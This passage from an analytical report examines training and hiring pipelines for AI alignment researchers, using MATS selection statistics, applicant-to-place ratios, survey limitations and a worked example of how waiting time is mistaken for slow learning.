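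Selection also limits how far the results apply. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and some mentors accepted fewer than 3% of theirs. The people accepted are well prepared, so they may learn faster under a mentor than ordinary newcomers. They may just as easily gain less, because they can already do much of what a mentor would teach.

Scholars had no record of their earlier answers when they rated themselves again. Some scores went down, perhaps because a scholar had discovered how much there was to know. If this happened to many scholars, the average gains understate what they learned, so self-assessment can underestimate learning as well as overestimate it.

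Scholars' answers to two questions about research managers, who meet with each scholar every week to check on their project, show how loose such estimates are. MATS asked scholars how much more they had accomplished because of these meetings, and the median answer was 10%. It also asked how many extra productive hours they had gained, and the median answer was 10 hours, although 10% of 400 hours is 40. Some scholars may have felt that the meetings improved their choices rather than giving them more working hours, but MATS regards the two questions as nearly the same.

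Mentors' ratings avoid the problem of self-assessment, but MATS reports that their average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, even though MATS had changed how it reviewed applications. The cohorts may have been equally good, or mentors may give about a 7 to anyone who does well enough. In the second case, the ratings would not show whether newcomers are getting better or being trained faster.

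The ratings support only the fairly modest claim that people who have already passed a demanding selection process feel more capable and have more contacts after ten weeks under a mentor, but usually still lack a publication. The research phase is therefore a poor guide to how long mentored work takes as a whole. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes the extension that follows, which lasts much longer and involves mentors less.

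### Waiting for a place

Competition for mentors has increased sharply. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for the following winter, and 2,210 for summer 2026. The table below adds the number of places for the cohorts where it is known.

| Cohort | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 8 |
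| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 offers | 18 |

An individual's chances may have fallen less than these ratios suggest, since many of the additional applicants may have been weak. But the figures leave out anyone who would have made a good researcher but did not apply.

The shortage comes partly from senior researchers' limited time, as employers told MATS, and partly from limited money. In winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so most mentors got fewer than they asked for. Almost all of them (95%) said another scholar would have taken time away from their own projects. According to MATS, 115 people applied to be mentors in summer 2025 and 57 mentored, so there were more willing mentors than places, though some of the others may not have been suitable.

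Applying takes few hours of work, but the process lasts many weeks. For summer 2026, MATS estimated that the general application would take one to two hours. Applications closed on 18 January, and decisions came between mid-March and early April. For autumn 2026, the deadline was 7 June and the programme began 16 weeks later. Applicants who get further have more to do. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records 31 hours, including nine interviews in one week, and describes this total as unusually high.

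A rejection usually means waiting for the next cohort. An applicant with a one-in-four chance each time will fail three times on average before getting in, which adds 18 months if there are two cohorts a year. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, which would cut the delay to 12 months if the applicant's chances stayed the same. A study of elapsed time would then show training as six months shorter, although the applicant would not have learned any faster.

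Newcomers who spend the wait studying or doing projects learn something. MATS found that people who apply again do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. They may have improved since their first attempt, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied. MATS notes that it would have to compare each person's earlier and later results to tell which.

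Applicants learn useful things during some selection processes. In winter 2023–24, Nanda admitted 30 people to five weeks of training and took ten of them into the research phase. The other 20 did not get a mentor, but they had attended his lectures, done a research project in pairs and found out whether the work suited them. Most of their five weeks should count as learning. Applicants get much less from a typical job application.

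### Mid-career applicants

The fullest evidence on applying for jobs comes from interviews with 18 mid-career professionals who were trying to enter the field and with seven organisation leaders and recruiters. The mid-career professionals had an average of 15 years' experience. Most reported spending hundreds of hours trying to make the change, including time on applications, courses, fellowships, conferences and mentoring programmes.

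One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months when applying for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders, and a work trial. Even if the interviews, trial and preparation took another 100 hours (an invented figure), the application would have taken less than a tenth of full-time working hours over those eight months.

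Organisations may have plenty of suitable candidates. One received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. But these judgements came from written applications, and another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Some of the 20 may therefore have lacked only a vacancy, while others may have had more to learn.

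Candidates often can't tell which group they belong to. Many received little or no explanation for their rejection, and seven interviewees saw better feedback as one of the field's main opportunities. Someone who doesn't know whether the problem was their skills, their CV or the number of applicants can't choose what to study next, which makes the wait longer and less useful.

Seven of the professionals had come to feel they could not keep going. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. If such people give up, a survey of working researchers will leave out some of the longest waits.

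These interviews apply only in part to alignment researchers. The professionals came from technology, policy, law, operations, communications and similar fields, and many wanted non-research roles. Research applicants can show a paper or code, whereas an operations manager has to persuade an employer that experience elsewhere will transfer. The hundreds of hours also include courses, not only waiting. Most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, which probably attracted people with difficult experiences to describe. The long queues and slow decisions are more likely to apply to researchers, since technical applicants such as Prometheus face them too.

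### How waiting gets counted as learning

In an invented example, Ines and Tom both need 1,000 focused hours to become useful researchers, and both work 25 hours a week. After 400 hours, Ines finds a mentor, and she finishes 40 weeks after she started. Tom is just as able but narrowly misses a place and gets one 26 weeks later. While he waits, he studies for 10 hours a week, mostly going over things he already knows.

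| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Useful focused hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours of revision while waiting | 0 | 260 |
| Elapsed time | 40 weeks | 66 weeks |
| Status after one year | Competent | Still in training |

A survey after one year would count Ines as a success and Tom as a slow learner or a failure. If programmes then doubled their places and Tom got in at once, he would also take 40 weeks, and training would appear to have improved in the survey.

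MATS's 2024 alumni survey did not separate people who had chosen independent research from people doing it while they looked for a job, so its results mix learning with waiting. It found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave more details, 64% had accepted an offer. The others were good enough to interest an employer but had not accepted a job, and the published summary doesn't include how long they had been looking.

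Surveys could better separate time spent learning from time spent waiting by asking how far each application got. Someone who keeps failing a programming test is probably still learning the skill. Someone who reaches several final interviews without an offer is probably waiting, at least in part. MATS's waiting list would also suit the proposed comparison between people who narrowly made a programme's cut-off and people who narrowly missed it. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and had about 63 people on the waiting list, so about a third of the people mentors approved could join only if a place came free. Any difference in when the two groups reached their first research job would include both the benefit of the programme and the delay caused by waiting.
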